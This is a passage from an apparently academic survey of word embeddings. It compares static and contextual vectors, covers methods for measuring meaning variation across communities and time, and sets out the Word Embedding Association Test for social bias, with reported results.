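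The results show that a word's standing meaning, if it has one, need not be in the input table, but they don't show that eliminativism is true of such models. A fixed picture of the word "horse" still identifies it, and the first few layers could learn to turn that picture into a vector for a large domestic animal regardless of the rest of the sentence. The standing meaning would then be in those layers' matrices.

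In ordinary models, some trace of the input vector persists through many layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each layer of several recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to identify a token from its contextual vector. Its accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the top. Information about the word's identity therefore doesn't decline steadily as the vector takes in more context.

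Rizwan and colleagues also compared sentences with paraphrases and with distractors, which reused most of the words but changed the meaning. A distractor might swap the colours in "a black dog beside a white cat". The shared words made the distractors' vectors too similar to those of the original sentences throughout the models, though less so in the later layers. Models trained specifically to compare texts still had trouble when only a colour, a size or a relation changed. This pattern would arise if the vectors kept part of each word's starting vector. But a vector that can be identified as "bank" need not contain a fixed meaning of the word, because a meaningless label would also make it identifiable.

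### Turning many vectors back into one

Another approach is to reduce a word's contextual vectors to a single static one and see how well it captures the word's meaning. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared two methods. In the first, they fed the word into the model on its own. In the second, they collected sentences containing the word, computed its vector in each, and averaged them:

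**v**(w) = (1/n) Σ_k **v**(w, sentence k)

When a model split a word into pieces, averaging the pieces' vectors worked best. (Ethayarajh's method, described earlier, took the vectors' first principal component instead.)

The tests used four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the cosines put the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 are the strictest sets because they measure true similarity, as between "car" and "automobile". A program shouldn't rate "car" and "road" as highly similar on these sets.

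Averaging did much better than single-word input, probably because BERT rarely or never saw a word alone in training. More sentences also helped. The test sets contain 2,005 different words, so 10,000 sentences is about 5 per word and a million is about 500.

| Vectors | RG65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
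| BERT, about 5 uses per word | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.304 |
| BERT, about 50 uses per word | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| BERT, about 500 uses per word | 0.724 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.395 |

The BERT scores come from the best layer for each test, which inflates them a little. With only the first layer and about 250 uses per word, BERT still beat word2vec on three of the tests but scored slightly lower than it on SimVerb, at 0.355.

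When each word's vector was averaged over around 50 uses, the best vectors came from the first quarter of BERT's layers, and scores dropped sharply above that. With more uses, the best layer moved upwards. In the 24-layer version of BERT, it went from layer 1 to layer 15 on SimLex as the number of sentences rose from 100,000 to a million. This is probably because vectors in higher layers vary more from use to use, so they benefit more from averaging over extra uses. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of uses, so going from 5 uses to 500 reduces it about tenfold.

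In the 12-layer version of RoBERTa, by contrast, the best vectors on all four tests came from layer 0, before any self-attention. They scored 0.510 on SimLex and beat word2vec on every test except RG65. Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters come from the same model's input layer, so these scores are independent evidence that its input vectors capture a good deal of word meaning.

### A fairer comparison with word2vec

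The published word2vec and GloVe vectors in that comparison were trained on different text from BERT. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, trained skip-gram on 1.28 billion words of Wikipedia and averaged BERT's vectors over sentences from the same text. Over five tests, skip-gram averaged 0.541 and the best single layer of BERT averaged 0.543. Skip-gram scored higher on WordSim (0.714 against 0.677), and BERT scored much higher on SimLex (0.520 against 0.406). Gupta and Jaggi had tuned skip-gram's settings on these same tests, which helped it, and BERT had already learned from more text than skip-gram. Still, the advantage of averaged vectors seems to lie mostly in separating similar words from merely related ones.

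Gupta and Jaggi also found that the benefit of averaging more sentences soon levelled off. They instead proposed training a new static vector for each word to predict the word from its sentence. One word2vec algorithm does this with the average of the neighbouring words' static vectors. Gupta and Jaggi used the average of BERT's contextual vectors for the sentence, which reflect word order and how words affect one another. The new static vectors scored 0.603 on average. Training with a contextual model can therefore improve static vectors, even though the finished vectors ignore context.

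### Single words in newer models

Larger models don't automatically produce better vectors for single words. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) fed individual words into 11 models and compared the results with word2vec and GloVe. One test used analogies, which ask for the word that is to c as b is to a. With the usual method of adding and subtracting vectors, OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 got 41 per cent right and a Google embedding model based on PaLM 2 got 40 per cent. GloVe scored 35 per cent, word2vec 32, Meta's LLaMA 2 only 14 and the newer LLaMA 3 just 5. With another method, GloVe beat ada-002, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

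The LLaMA models may have scored low because Mahajan and colleagues took vectors from the last layer, which in a generative model mainly serves to predict the next token. The OpenAI and Google models, by contrast, were designed to produce vectors for comparison. The low scores therefore don't show that the LLaMA models lack information about words.

The study also shows that the vector for a word on its own can be a poor match for the word's vectors in sentences. For LLaMA 2, a word's vectors in paraphrases of one sentence were about 41 degrees apart on average, but they were 73 degrees from the vector for the word alone. In sentences that used the word in different senses, the average angle from the word-alone vector was 88 degrees, almost a right angle. If all the uses share a core, the vector for the word alone doesn't capture it in that layer.

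Mahajan and colleagues judged OLMo, an open generative model, best at recognizing multiple senses of words in sentences because its angle between senses was the largest, at 64 degrees. But its angle between paraphrases was also large, at 43 degrees. SimCSE, a much smaller encoder trained to compare sentences, separated changes of sense from changes of wording more clearly, with angles of 55 and 25 degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the sentences, so results on ordinary writing could differ.

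Adding a short prompt before a word can greatly improve the word's vector. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gave seven embedding models words both on their own and after a short prompt, such as "meaning:" or "Represent the semantic concept:". On SimLex, the best prompt raised the score of a Cohere model from 0.600 to 0.692, that of Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding model from 0.286 to 0.567, and that of Voyage AI's voyage-3 from −0.071 to 0.587. For comparison, Ranjan lists scores of 0.44 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe, both static models.

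Ranjan chose the best prompt for each model on the same pairs used for the final score, so the gains are somewhat too high. But the Cohere model beat word2vec even with bare words, and voyage-3's gains are far too large for selection to explain. Voyage-3 evidently failed on bare words more because the input was unusual than because the model lacked information about them. Some prompts lowered scores; putting "The word" before each word took OpenAI's larger model from 0.566 to 0.494 on SimLex.

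Using the same prompt for every word produces one vector per word, which is effectively a static embedding. Since only the word varies, whatever makes "car" resemble "automobile" must be stored in the model and linked to those words. An average over sentences is weaker evidence of such stored information, because the surrounding text could supply some of the similarity. But different prompts give different vectors and different similarities, so no one vector is the correct one for the word out of context.

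### When one vector is enough

One vector per word works well when the question is about words in general. People who rate the similarity of "car" and "automobile" do so without seeing the words in a sentence, so a vector that summarizes typical uses suits the task reasonably well. One vector can also be enough for texts on a single subject, where most words have one dominant sense.

Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, trained word2vec on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about nature. They compared the cosines between its word vectors for ten animals with people's ratings of how similar the animals were. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.42 for BERT and 0.15 for word2vec trained on all of Wikipedia, about 2 billion words. A word2vec model trained on articles about transport had a correlation of 0.71 for ten vehicles, only slightly better than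 BERT's 0.67. The test covered only twenty objects, but it shows that the choice of training text can matter more than sensitivity to the sentence. Selecting the articles by topic in effect supplied the context in advance, because it left out texts that use "bear" to mean a falling stock market.

A single vector per word is not enough when the answer depends on a particular use of the word. In the Word-in-Context test, a static model represents the shared word identically in both uses, so it can only guess whether the meaning is the same. When choosing a dictionary sense from the word alone, about the best it can do is always pick the most common one, which was far less accurate than the trained bi-encoder in Philippov and colleagues' test. A program can do better by also using the static vectors of neighbouring words, but it is then using context.

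### Why a good average doesn't prove a fixed meaning

Bommasani and colleagues also used their averages to study social bias, but they left open whether an average reliably represents the model it comes from. The researcher computes the average, and the model itself may never use it. Suppose a model gives "bank" one vector near words about money and a very different one near words about rivers. The average would do well on a test of whether "bank" is related to "money" and to "river", even though the model never gave "bank" that vector in any sentence.

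An eliminativist could also expect good averages. A listener who had no entry for "bank" and remembered only a thousand separate uses of it could still average those memories into a sensible summary of the word. Arora and colleagues showed that a static vector is itself close to a summary of a word's average context. A good average therefore shows that a word's uses have something in common, which both sides accept.

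To test whether a model relies on a fixed meaning for a word, researchers would have to change that supposed meaning without changing the rest of the model. For example, they could remove from the input vector for "horse" whatever marks it as an animal, keep enough for the model to identify the word, and see whether the model still interpreted "The horse was tired" correctly. If it did, the later layers must be able to supply the missing information. Bochkov's experiment comes closest to this test, but his models had the meaningless vectors from the start of training and could learn to compensate. A model trained with ordinary input vectors might depend on them much more.

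## How each kind of model captures differences between social groups and periods

A word's meaning also varies between groups of speakers. "Python" usually means a programming language on a Reddit forum about computing careers, but a type of spacecraft on a forum about the video game Elite Dangerous. Meanings change over time too, as when "gay" stopped meaning cheerful. To study such differences with static embeddings, researchers usually train a separate model on each group's or period's text. With a contextual encoder, they usually use one model for all the text and compare the vectors it computes for a word's occurrences in each group or period.

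### One space per group or decade

If word2vec learns only from one forum's comments, its vectors reflect only that forum's uses of each word. But researchers can't directly compare the vector for "python" from one forum's model with the vector from another's, because the axes of each space are arbitrary. Skip-gram's training objective depends only on dot products, and rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Even two runs on the same text can produce spaces that are nearly the same except for a rotation.

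The usual solution is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky applied to historical word vectors in 2016. It rotates one space to match the other as closely as possible. Put the vectors of all the words that the two models share into tables A and B, with one word per row and the words in the same order. Then find the matrix Q that minimizes

‖AQ − B‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

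The double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The condition allows Q only to rotate or reflect the space, so lengths and angles within A stay the same. The singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, where U and V rotate or reflect and Σ only stretches. Removing Σ gives the solution, Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose that each word vector has two numbers and that a model of one decade has "river" at (1, 0), "money" at (0, 1) and "bank" at (0.6, 0.8). A model of a later decade has "river" at (0, 1), "money" at (−1, 0) and "bank" at (−0.6, 0.8). The second space is rotated a quarter turn from the first, since "river" and "money" have both turned by 90 degrees. This rotation makes the change in "bank" look large, because the raw cosine between its two vectors is only 0.28. Rotating the first space to match the second moves its "bank" to (−0.8, 0.6) and raises the cosine to 0.96. After this alignment,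 "bank" has moved only about 16 degrees, towards "river".

Alignment relies on most words keeping roughly the same relations to one another. If two groups use nearly all words differently, the best rotation spreads the differences over the whole vocabulary, and no word can safely be treated as unchanged. Small collections also produce noisy vectors, so a difference between two groups means little unless it exceeds the difference between two random halves of one group's text.

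One way to compare models without aligning their spaces is to list a word's nearest neighbours in each. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) describes an earlier study in which the neighbours of "gay" changed over the twentieth century from words like "cheerful" and "frolicsome" to words like "lesbian" and "bisexual". It also cites Hamilton and colleagues' finding that frequent words change meaning more slowly and words with several senses change faster.

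The finding about words with several senses is harder to interpret, because a static vector blends a word's senses. If the split of a word's uses between two unrelated senses went from 70/30 to 50/50, a frequency-weighted blend would turn by about 22 degrees, although neither sense was new or had changed. From the vector alone, a reader can't distinguish this from a real change of meaning.

### A rich–poor axis across the twentieth century

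Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know how Americans' shared ideas about social class had changed over a century. They trained ten word2vec models, one for each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s, on the Google Ngrams collection of text from millions of books. In each model they constructed an axis for affluence from pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor" or "priceless" and "worthless". They subtracted the second vector of each pair from the first and averaged the differences:

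axis = (1/P) Σ (**p**₁ − **p**₂)

where P is the number of pairs. A word's score is its cosine with the axis, so a positive score means an association with wealth and a negative one an association with poverty. In the researchers' illustration, golf and tennis fall on the rich side, boxing and camping on the poor side, and baseball near the middle. Averaging many pairs matters because any single pair carries other meanings too. Axes from 10 pairs and from 40 gave similar results.

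The axis comes from the same space as the words scored on it, so rotating the space doesn't change the scores, and the spaces for different decades don't need to be aligned. Researchers can also measure the angle between two axes, such as affluence and education, and follow it over time.

To check that the scores reflect what people think, they surveyed 398 Americans in 2016 and 2017. The respondents rated 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, on scales from 0 to 100. One scale, for example, ran from "very working class" to "very upper class". The table gives the correlations between the average ratings and the scores from a word2vec model of books published from 2000 to 2012, and from two widely used sets of vectors.

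| Scale | Books (word2vec) | Google News (word2vec) | Web pages (GloVe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Race | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The correlations for class are moderate. A correlation of 0.53 means that the scores from books account for only 28 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The race scores from books were so poor that the researchers left race out of their historical analysis. One difficulty is that an axis from "black" to "white" also picks up associations with colour. For an earlier period, they used a 1958 study in which 30 college students rated words on 20 scales, such as kind–cruel. The 1950s model's scores correlated positively with these ratings on all 20 scales, and above 0.60 on six.

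Throughout the twentieth century, affluence was closely associated with status and cultivated taste, and only weakly with owning a business rather than working for one. Education's association with affluence changed most, from weak at the start of the century to stronger than any other dimension's by the end. In the early decades, when two words were equally associated with cultivation, the one more associated with education tended to be slightly less associated with affluence. By the 1990s, education was strongly associated with affluence independently of cultivation.

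Affluence was also slightly feminine, even though men earned and owned more. In the 1900s model, the ten nouns most associated with affluence included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which were strongly feminine. The axis therefore measures what books associate with wealth, which can differ from who has it. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a fairly elite "literary public", because people who write books are not representative of Americans.

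### What a pooled space does to minority usage

A word's vector from a mixed collection of text averages over the writers who use the word as well as its senses. Arseniev-Koehler (2021) notes in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* that the single vector for "bank" captures patterns across all the writers and regions in the training data. If a small community gives a word an unrelated meaning, that meaning is therefore as hard to detect in the vector as a rare sense.

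Google Ngrams leaves out some minority usage before training begins. The version Kozlowski and colleagues used contains only five-word sequences that occur more than 40 times in all the scanned books, so it excludes unusual phrasings. They consider it poorly suited to studying meanings specific to a subculture.

Training a separate model on each group's text prevents groups with more text from dominating the word vectors, but it requires enough text from each group. The groups whose usage is most obscured when all the text is pooled have often written too little to train good vectors of their own.

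A single vector space can still show how a collection of text describes different groups. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn (2026) describe Nelson's earlier study of narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, which represented Black women and White women by adding and subtracting vectors. Both groups were closer to domestic life than men were. Black women were more strongly associated with the economy, and White women with high culture.

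Nelson and Einhorn treat such results as evidence about how the world looked from different social positions. This interpretation is generous, because the vectors come from everyone whose words are in the collection. They therefore show where the narratives placed Black women more directly than how Black women used words like "work" or "home". Showing how Black women used these words would require separating the text by author.

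### Comparing uses within one contextual model

With a contextual encoder, every group's occurrences already have vectors in the same space, so there is nothing to align. A researcher collects the vectors for a word from two groups and can then compare them in several ways. A simple one is the average cosine between every use in one group and every use in the other:

average pairwise similarity = [1/(N₁N₂)] Σ_i Σ_j cos(**a**_i, **b**_j)

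Another way to compare groups or periods is to sort a word's contextual vectors into clusters and compare how often each group's uses fall into each cluster. If a word's existing senses become more or less common but don't change, the clusters can stay where they are while their shares change. A static vector can't distinguish this from a change in the senses themselves.

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, applied clustering to two months of comments from 474 Reddit communities. They took 80,000 comments from each, so that the biggest communities wouldn't dominate. For each of about 13,000 common words, they computed BERT vectors for 500 randomly chosen uses and grouped them with k-means. They then assigned the remaining uses to the nearest cluster. To find meanings typical of a community, they scored each cluster, or sense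 n, in each community s:

score = log [P(n | s) / P(n)] / −log P(n, s)

The numerator is positive if the community uses the sense more often than Reddit as a whole does, and zero if both use it equally often. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1 and stops very rare senses from dominating. A word's score in a community is the score of its most common sense there.

In a libertarian community, for example, "nap" is an acronym for the "non-aggression principle". Its sense score there was 0.35, while a similar score based only on how often the community used the word was 0.19. Many communities mention naps, so counting the word alone makes the libertarian usage look less distinctive than it is.

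Lucy and Bamman checked the method against glossaries that users had written for 57 of the communities. Words in a community's glossary had a median sense score of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for other words. About 31 per cent of the glossary words they could score were in the top 2 per cent of all scores. Another method, which groups uses by the words BERT would substitute for the target, did better on standard tests but took a median of 23 hours per community, compared with 29 minutes for the first method. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.92, so the faster one seems good enough for this purpose.

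In a community of people who don't want children, "spawn" is a word for children, but clustering BERT's vectors wrongly groups this use with the gaming sense, the creation of characters or items. Clustering may also miss rare senses. A sense that accounts for 1 per cent of a word's uses would supply about five of the 500 examples, perhaps too few to form a cluster. A minority's uses can therefore disappear when a researcher clusters a pooled sample, even if the contextual model gives them separate vectors.

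High scores can also reflect a community's subject more than its identity. For example, a forum about watches uses "dial" for a watch face, a sense that any dictionary lists. More broadly, Lucy and Bamman find that communities with the most distinctive language, in words or in senses, tend to be medium-sized, with active, loyal users who interact in dense networks. This is a correlation, and a specialized hobby could produce both the vocabulary and the loyal users.

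### Cultural axes for contextual vectors

Researchers can also build axes like Kozlowski and colleagues' rich–poor axis from contextual vectors, and measure single sentences along them. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) builds each axis from two opposing sets of WordNet adjectives, such as words for clean and words for dirty. It averages BERT's vectors for each set over Wikipedia sentences and subtracts one average from the other.

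Opposites often occur in similar sentences, which makes the two ends of an axis hard to separate. The researchers therefore chose sentences that strongly favour one end. They hid the adjective in each of up to 1,000 sentences and had BERT estimate how well its synonyms and antonyms would fit the gap. They discarded sentences where the antonyms fitted better on average, then kept the 100 where the synonyms fitted best. They also standardized the vectors, as Timkey and van Schijndel had recommended for dealing with dominant dimensions.

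To test the axes, they removed one adjective at a time and checked whether it fell nearer its own end of the axis. Of 723 axes, 512 passed when BERT used selected sentences and standardizing, compared with 503 for GloVe and 393 for BERT with random sentences and no standardizing. Three students then ranked five methods by how well the top adjectives suited groups of occupations, such as health or sport. The selected and standardized BERT axes had an average rank of 1.97 (lower is better), GloVe 3.49 and the basic BERT version 3.58. BERT with standardizing but random sentences also ranked ahead of GloVe, at 2.64, but only BERT with both standardizing and selected sentences beat GloVe on the first test as well.

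The next experiment tested whether the axes could measure a word's context separately from the word itself. The researchers took the Wikipedia article on each occupation and replaced the occupation's name with "person". The vectors for "person" then had much the same top adjectives whatever the occupation, because the word itself affected them more than its context did. Differences appeared only after the researchers compared each group of vectors with what was typical of "person" in all the articles. For sports occupations, one of the largest shifts was towards "spry", "gymnastic" and "sporty".

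They then studied fourteen years of posts from online communities of men with extreme views about women. They replaced words for women with "person" or "people" so that they could measure hostility in the surrounding text separately from the choice of insult. The text around these words was more "detestable", "sickening" and "dirty" than in ordinary relationship forums, and was most negative between late 2017 and mid-2019. A separate static model for each month would have needed enough text from that month, and couldn't have shown which sentences were the most hostile.

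A position on an axis can still be ambiguous. For example, health occupations scored as "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people. If the contexts around women score as unpleasant, the writers may consider women unpleasant, or they may be describing unpleasant things that happen to women. Reading the sentences with the most extreme scores can help show which is the case.

### A difference that counts detected and BERTje did not

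Hoeken (2022), in *Using Language Models for Analyzing Semantic Variation between Dutch Social Communities*, compared the two approaches on the same text from two Reddit communities. Poldersocialisme was on the far left of Dutch politics, and Forum Democratie was on the far right. Hoeken expected the communities to use political words such as "klimaat" (climate), "links" (left) and "kapitalisme" (capitalism) differently.

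For the static approach, Hoeken used one long vector of word associations per community, with a pointwise mutual information score for each neighbouring word and negative scores set to zero. These vectors need no rotation, because each entry belongs to a known word and Hoeken could keep the words that occurred in both communities. The contextual approach used BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, further trained on comments from both communities.

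Hoeken also split the right-wing comments at random into two halves and compared the halves with each other. The table shows the average similarities for twelve political words.

| Vectors | Between communities | Within the right-wing community |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations (counts) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| BERTje | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The 0.12 is hard to interpret without the comparison between halves, because even vectors from the same community had a similarity of only 0.24. For all twelve words, the count-based vectors were less similar between the communities than within one. Unequal amounts of text may explain part of the gap for "vaccinatie" (vaccination), which occurred 99 times in the left-wing comments and about 700 times in each right-wing half. But "links" occurred more than 5,000 times in all three sets, and its similarity was still 0.10 between communities, compared with 0.20 within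 one.

BERTje's vectors showed no such pattern for any of the words. Leaving out the extra training or using only the top layer lowered the similarities but produced no gap.

One possible explanation is that pretraining outweighs the new text. BERTje had learned from far more general Dutch than either community wrote, so its vectors may stay closer to the meanings most people use. To test this, Hoeken replaced "klimaat" with "liberaal" (liberal) throughout one half of the right-wing comments, so that "liberaal" appeared in sentences about the climate. If context determined the vectors, the similarity to left-wing uses of "liberaal" should have fallen from 0.76 towards 0.34, the score for "klimaat". It fell only to 0.71, and it hardly changed in the model without extra training.

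Those figures come from all the layers joined together. In a similar swap, Hoeken replaced "links" with "vaccinatie" and used only the top layer. The similarity dropped from 0.71 to 0.50, much closer to the 0.43 for "links". The top layer of the further-trained model was therefore highly sensitive to context, yet it still showed no difference between the communities. Hoeken acknowledges that this counts against insensitivity to context as the explanation. The small effect across all the layers may come partly from the word's own input vector, which residual connections carry up through the layers.

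A better explanation may be that the two methods measure different things. The nearest neighbours of "klimaat" (climate) included "hysterie" (hysteria) for the right-wing community and "noodtoestand" (state of emergency) for the left-wing one. Both communities were talking about the climate but disagreed about how serious the problem was. Counts pick up such differences because they record which words appear nearby. An encoder could correctly represent both uses as references to the climate but miss the communities' attitudes. With "python" or "nap", by contrast, the communities use the same word to mean different things.

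The count-based result should also be interpreted with caution. Hoeken added twelve everyday control words, such as "tafel" (table) and "blauw" (blue), and found a similar gap, 0.07 between communities and 0.15 within one. Either the communities use almost all words differently, or the method also picks up differences in topic. "Blauw" often described tax authorities' envelopes in one community and Twitter verification badges in the other, though the colour was the same. The vectors also do not account for negation or sarcasm. "Innovatie" (innovation) was a close neighbour of "kapitalisme" in the left-wing comments, although writers there often denied that capitalism produced innovation.

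BERTje's result is also limited because the average pairwise similarity depends mainly on the centre of each group's vectors, so it can miss differences in how varied the uses are. Even if the scores were equal when rounded to two decimals, the communities' average vectors could still differ by several degrees. This measure showed no difference between the communities in BERTje's vectors, but a model trained to compare meanings might show one.

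### Detecting change over time, from 2020 onwards

Studies of historical change at first produced a similar surprise. The standard task is to rank words by how much their meanings changed between two collections of text from different periods. *Dynamic Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2020) reports that contextual vectors were still doing worse at this than static ones in 2020. Researchers suspected the influence of pretraining and also the test data, which reduced words to their dictionary forms, whereas BERT had learned from ordinary sentences. Hoeken tried both kinds of text with BERTje, but there was no community difference to detect in either, so the experiment couldn't settle whether the dictionary forms were to blame.

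Contextual models have since overtaken static ones, largely because they were trained specifically on word meaning. In 2023, Pierluigi Cassotti and colleagues introduced XL-LEXEME, an encoder trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether a shared word has the same meaning in both. It beat the previous best results on the English, German and Swedish data from a 2020 competition. In 2024, Francesco Periti and Nina Tahmasebi compared contextual models under equal conditions and found that XL-LEXEME was the strongest encoder and performed about as well as GPT-4.

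This agrees with the evidence on word senses, where raw cosines between BERT's vectors were only a fair guide to a word's sense, but training made the information much easier to use. The early results therefore depended on how researchers read the vectors as well as on what the vectors contained. However, such training might not help with a word like "klimaat", because a model trained to ignore everything except sense could be even less sensitive to a difference in attitude.

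### Adding the speaker, place or time

Instead of relying on the text to reveal its origin, a model can take the origin as an input. Hofmann and colleagues changed BERT's input layer so that a word's starting vector depends on who wrote the text and when. For word k in social setting i at time j, the starting vector is

**e**_ij = **ẽ** + **o**_ij

where **ẽ** is BERT's usual input vector for the word and **o**_ij is an adjustment. A small neural network computes the adjustment from the word's usual vector and a vector for the social setting, which could be a user, a Reddit community or a field of science. That second vector also reflects the setting's connections to others, such as shared authors or friendships between users. BERT then processes the adjusted vectors as usual.

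Most words mean much the same everywhere, so training penalizes large adjustments. It also penalizes sudden changes from one period to the next:

penalty = λ_a |**o**_ij|² + λ_w |**o**_ij − **o**_i,j−1|²

The researchers made λ_w a thousand times λ_a, so an adjustment can grow large if the text supports it, but only gradually. All periods share the same anchor, BERT's usual input vector, so researchers don't need to align separate spaces afterwards.

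The adjustments identified some real changes. On Reddit between September 2019 and April 2020, "isolating" and "testing" were among the words that varied most, as their pandemic meanings spread. In summaries of scientific papers, the machine-learning sense of "network" was already present in computer science and physics in 2013 and then spread mostly between fields that shared authors. The medical sense of "mask" more often appeared in Reddit communities with no connection to those that already had it, presumably because everyone was hearing the same news.

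Adding social and time information gave small, mixed gains in prediction. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at a blank, so lower is better. The added information lowered perplexity from 3.530 to 3.513 on the scientific summaries but raised it from 9.555 to 9.596 on Reddit. When models judged whether product reviews were positive, it raised one score from 0.890 to 0.896 and another from 0.966 to 0.968. Removing time generally did more harm than removing the social setting.

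*LMSOC* (Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi, 2021) adds a vector representing a place or a year to the model's input, without changing the words' input vectors. Self-attention can then mix it into the vector for any word. Nearby cities have similar vectors, so the model can make a reasonable guess about a city missing from its training data. The researchers trained it on 10 million tweets from users in ten American cities and tested it on the country's 50 largest, with sentences such as "I reside in the state of ___".

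The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The model scored 0.78, compared with 0.28 for BERT without location and 0.41 for a version that added a separate code for each city. When prompted for a city the speaker might drive to for work, the model's answers were a median of 178 kilometres away, compared with 957 for BERT.

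These gains are much larger than Hofmann and colleagues', but the tests depend almost entirely on the added information. Nobody could complete "I reside in the state of ___" from the words alone. Success shows that the model can use a speaker's location to recover facts about the place, but not that its vector for an ordinary word matches what people there mean by it. Both methods also require information about who wrote a text, or where or when it was written, which many collections don't record.

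### Models without a standpoint

Without such inputs, neither kind of model has direct information about who is speaking. Arseniev-Koehler traces the problem to structuralism, the theory that a language is a coherent system shared by all its speakers. Static models fit that theory closely because they give each word one vector for all speakers. Contextual models let a word's meaning vary with the surrounding words, but not directly with who produced the text, where or why. Arseniev-Koehler cites evidence that people interpret "awesome" differently depending on their age, gender and neighbourhood.

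Text often contains clues about who wrote it. A long comment may include slang, a place name or a political opinion, and an encoder can use any of these when it computes the vector for another word. These clues help least with short messages and with groups whose language is rare in the model's training data.

Arseniev-Koehler also questions measuring every social distinction as a line between two opposites. Gender fits this pattern unusually well, while other concepts may have a different structure. Consistent with this, Kozlowski and colleagues found that their gender scores matched survey respondents' ratings better than their class or race scores did in all three sets of vectors.

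Developers can also decide in advance whose language a model should represent. Jack Grieve and colleagues argued in 2024 that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers chose one. Its training text always over-represents some people, places and kinds of writing. On this view, developers should define the variety they want and collect text that represents it, as a linguist would when studying a dialect.

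Nelson and Einhorn raise a similar concern from sociology. They write that when researchers trained an embedding on one community or era, "the corpus was the perspective." Large generative models combine so many languages, communities and periods that their vectors no longer correspond to any recognizable group. These models can use far more context than word2vec or BERT, but it is less clear whose culture they represent. Nelson and Einhorn also point to emerging evidence that such models have difficulty reproducing the variety found in real populations, and researchers who once worried mainly about bias now worry about sameness as well.

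One provisional solution is to steer a large model towards a particular perspective, which assumes that the model still contains that perspective and that researchers can recover it. Another is to train a model only on text from a defined group or period, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for each decade. A contextual model trained this way would have no general pretraining to pull its vectors towards majority meanings. But it would need a great deal of text, and the groups and periods that pooled models represent worst are the least likely to have left enough.

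## Social bias in static embeddings and what merged senses hide

Kozlowski and colleagues used word vectors to study associations with wealth in books. Computer scientists use similar methods to look for social bias, such as a link between women's names and family life or between Black Americans' names and unpleasant words. Static embeddings make this harder when a word has several senses, because they give each word only one vector. The vector for "black", for example, covers both a colour and a racial group.

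### The association test

The best-known measure of bias in static embeddings is based on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Participants tend to be faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, which psychologists take as evidence that people associate flowers with pleasantness.

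Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

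s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over B

Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, illustrate gender association with the word "home". If its cosines with three male words are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25, and its cosines with three female words are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.80, the association is the difference between the two means, 0.21 − 0.76 = −0.55, so "home" leans female.

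The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all target words

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. A positive value means that X leans towards A more than Y does. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. The test statistic is the sum of the associations in X minus the sum in Y. The test pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and calculates the statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, so a p-value of 0.001 would mean that about 13 of them gave a larger statistic.

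### Human associations in web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to published GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They used the word lists from eight earlier studies with human participants and replicated every result.

| Targets | Attributes | Effect in people | Effect in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
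| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
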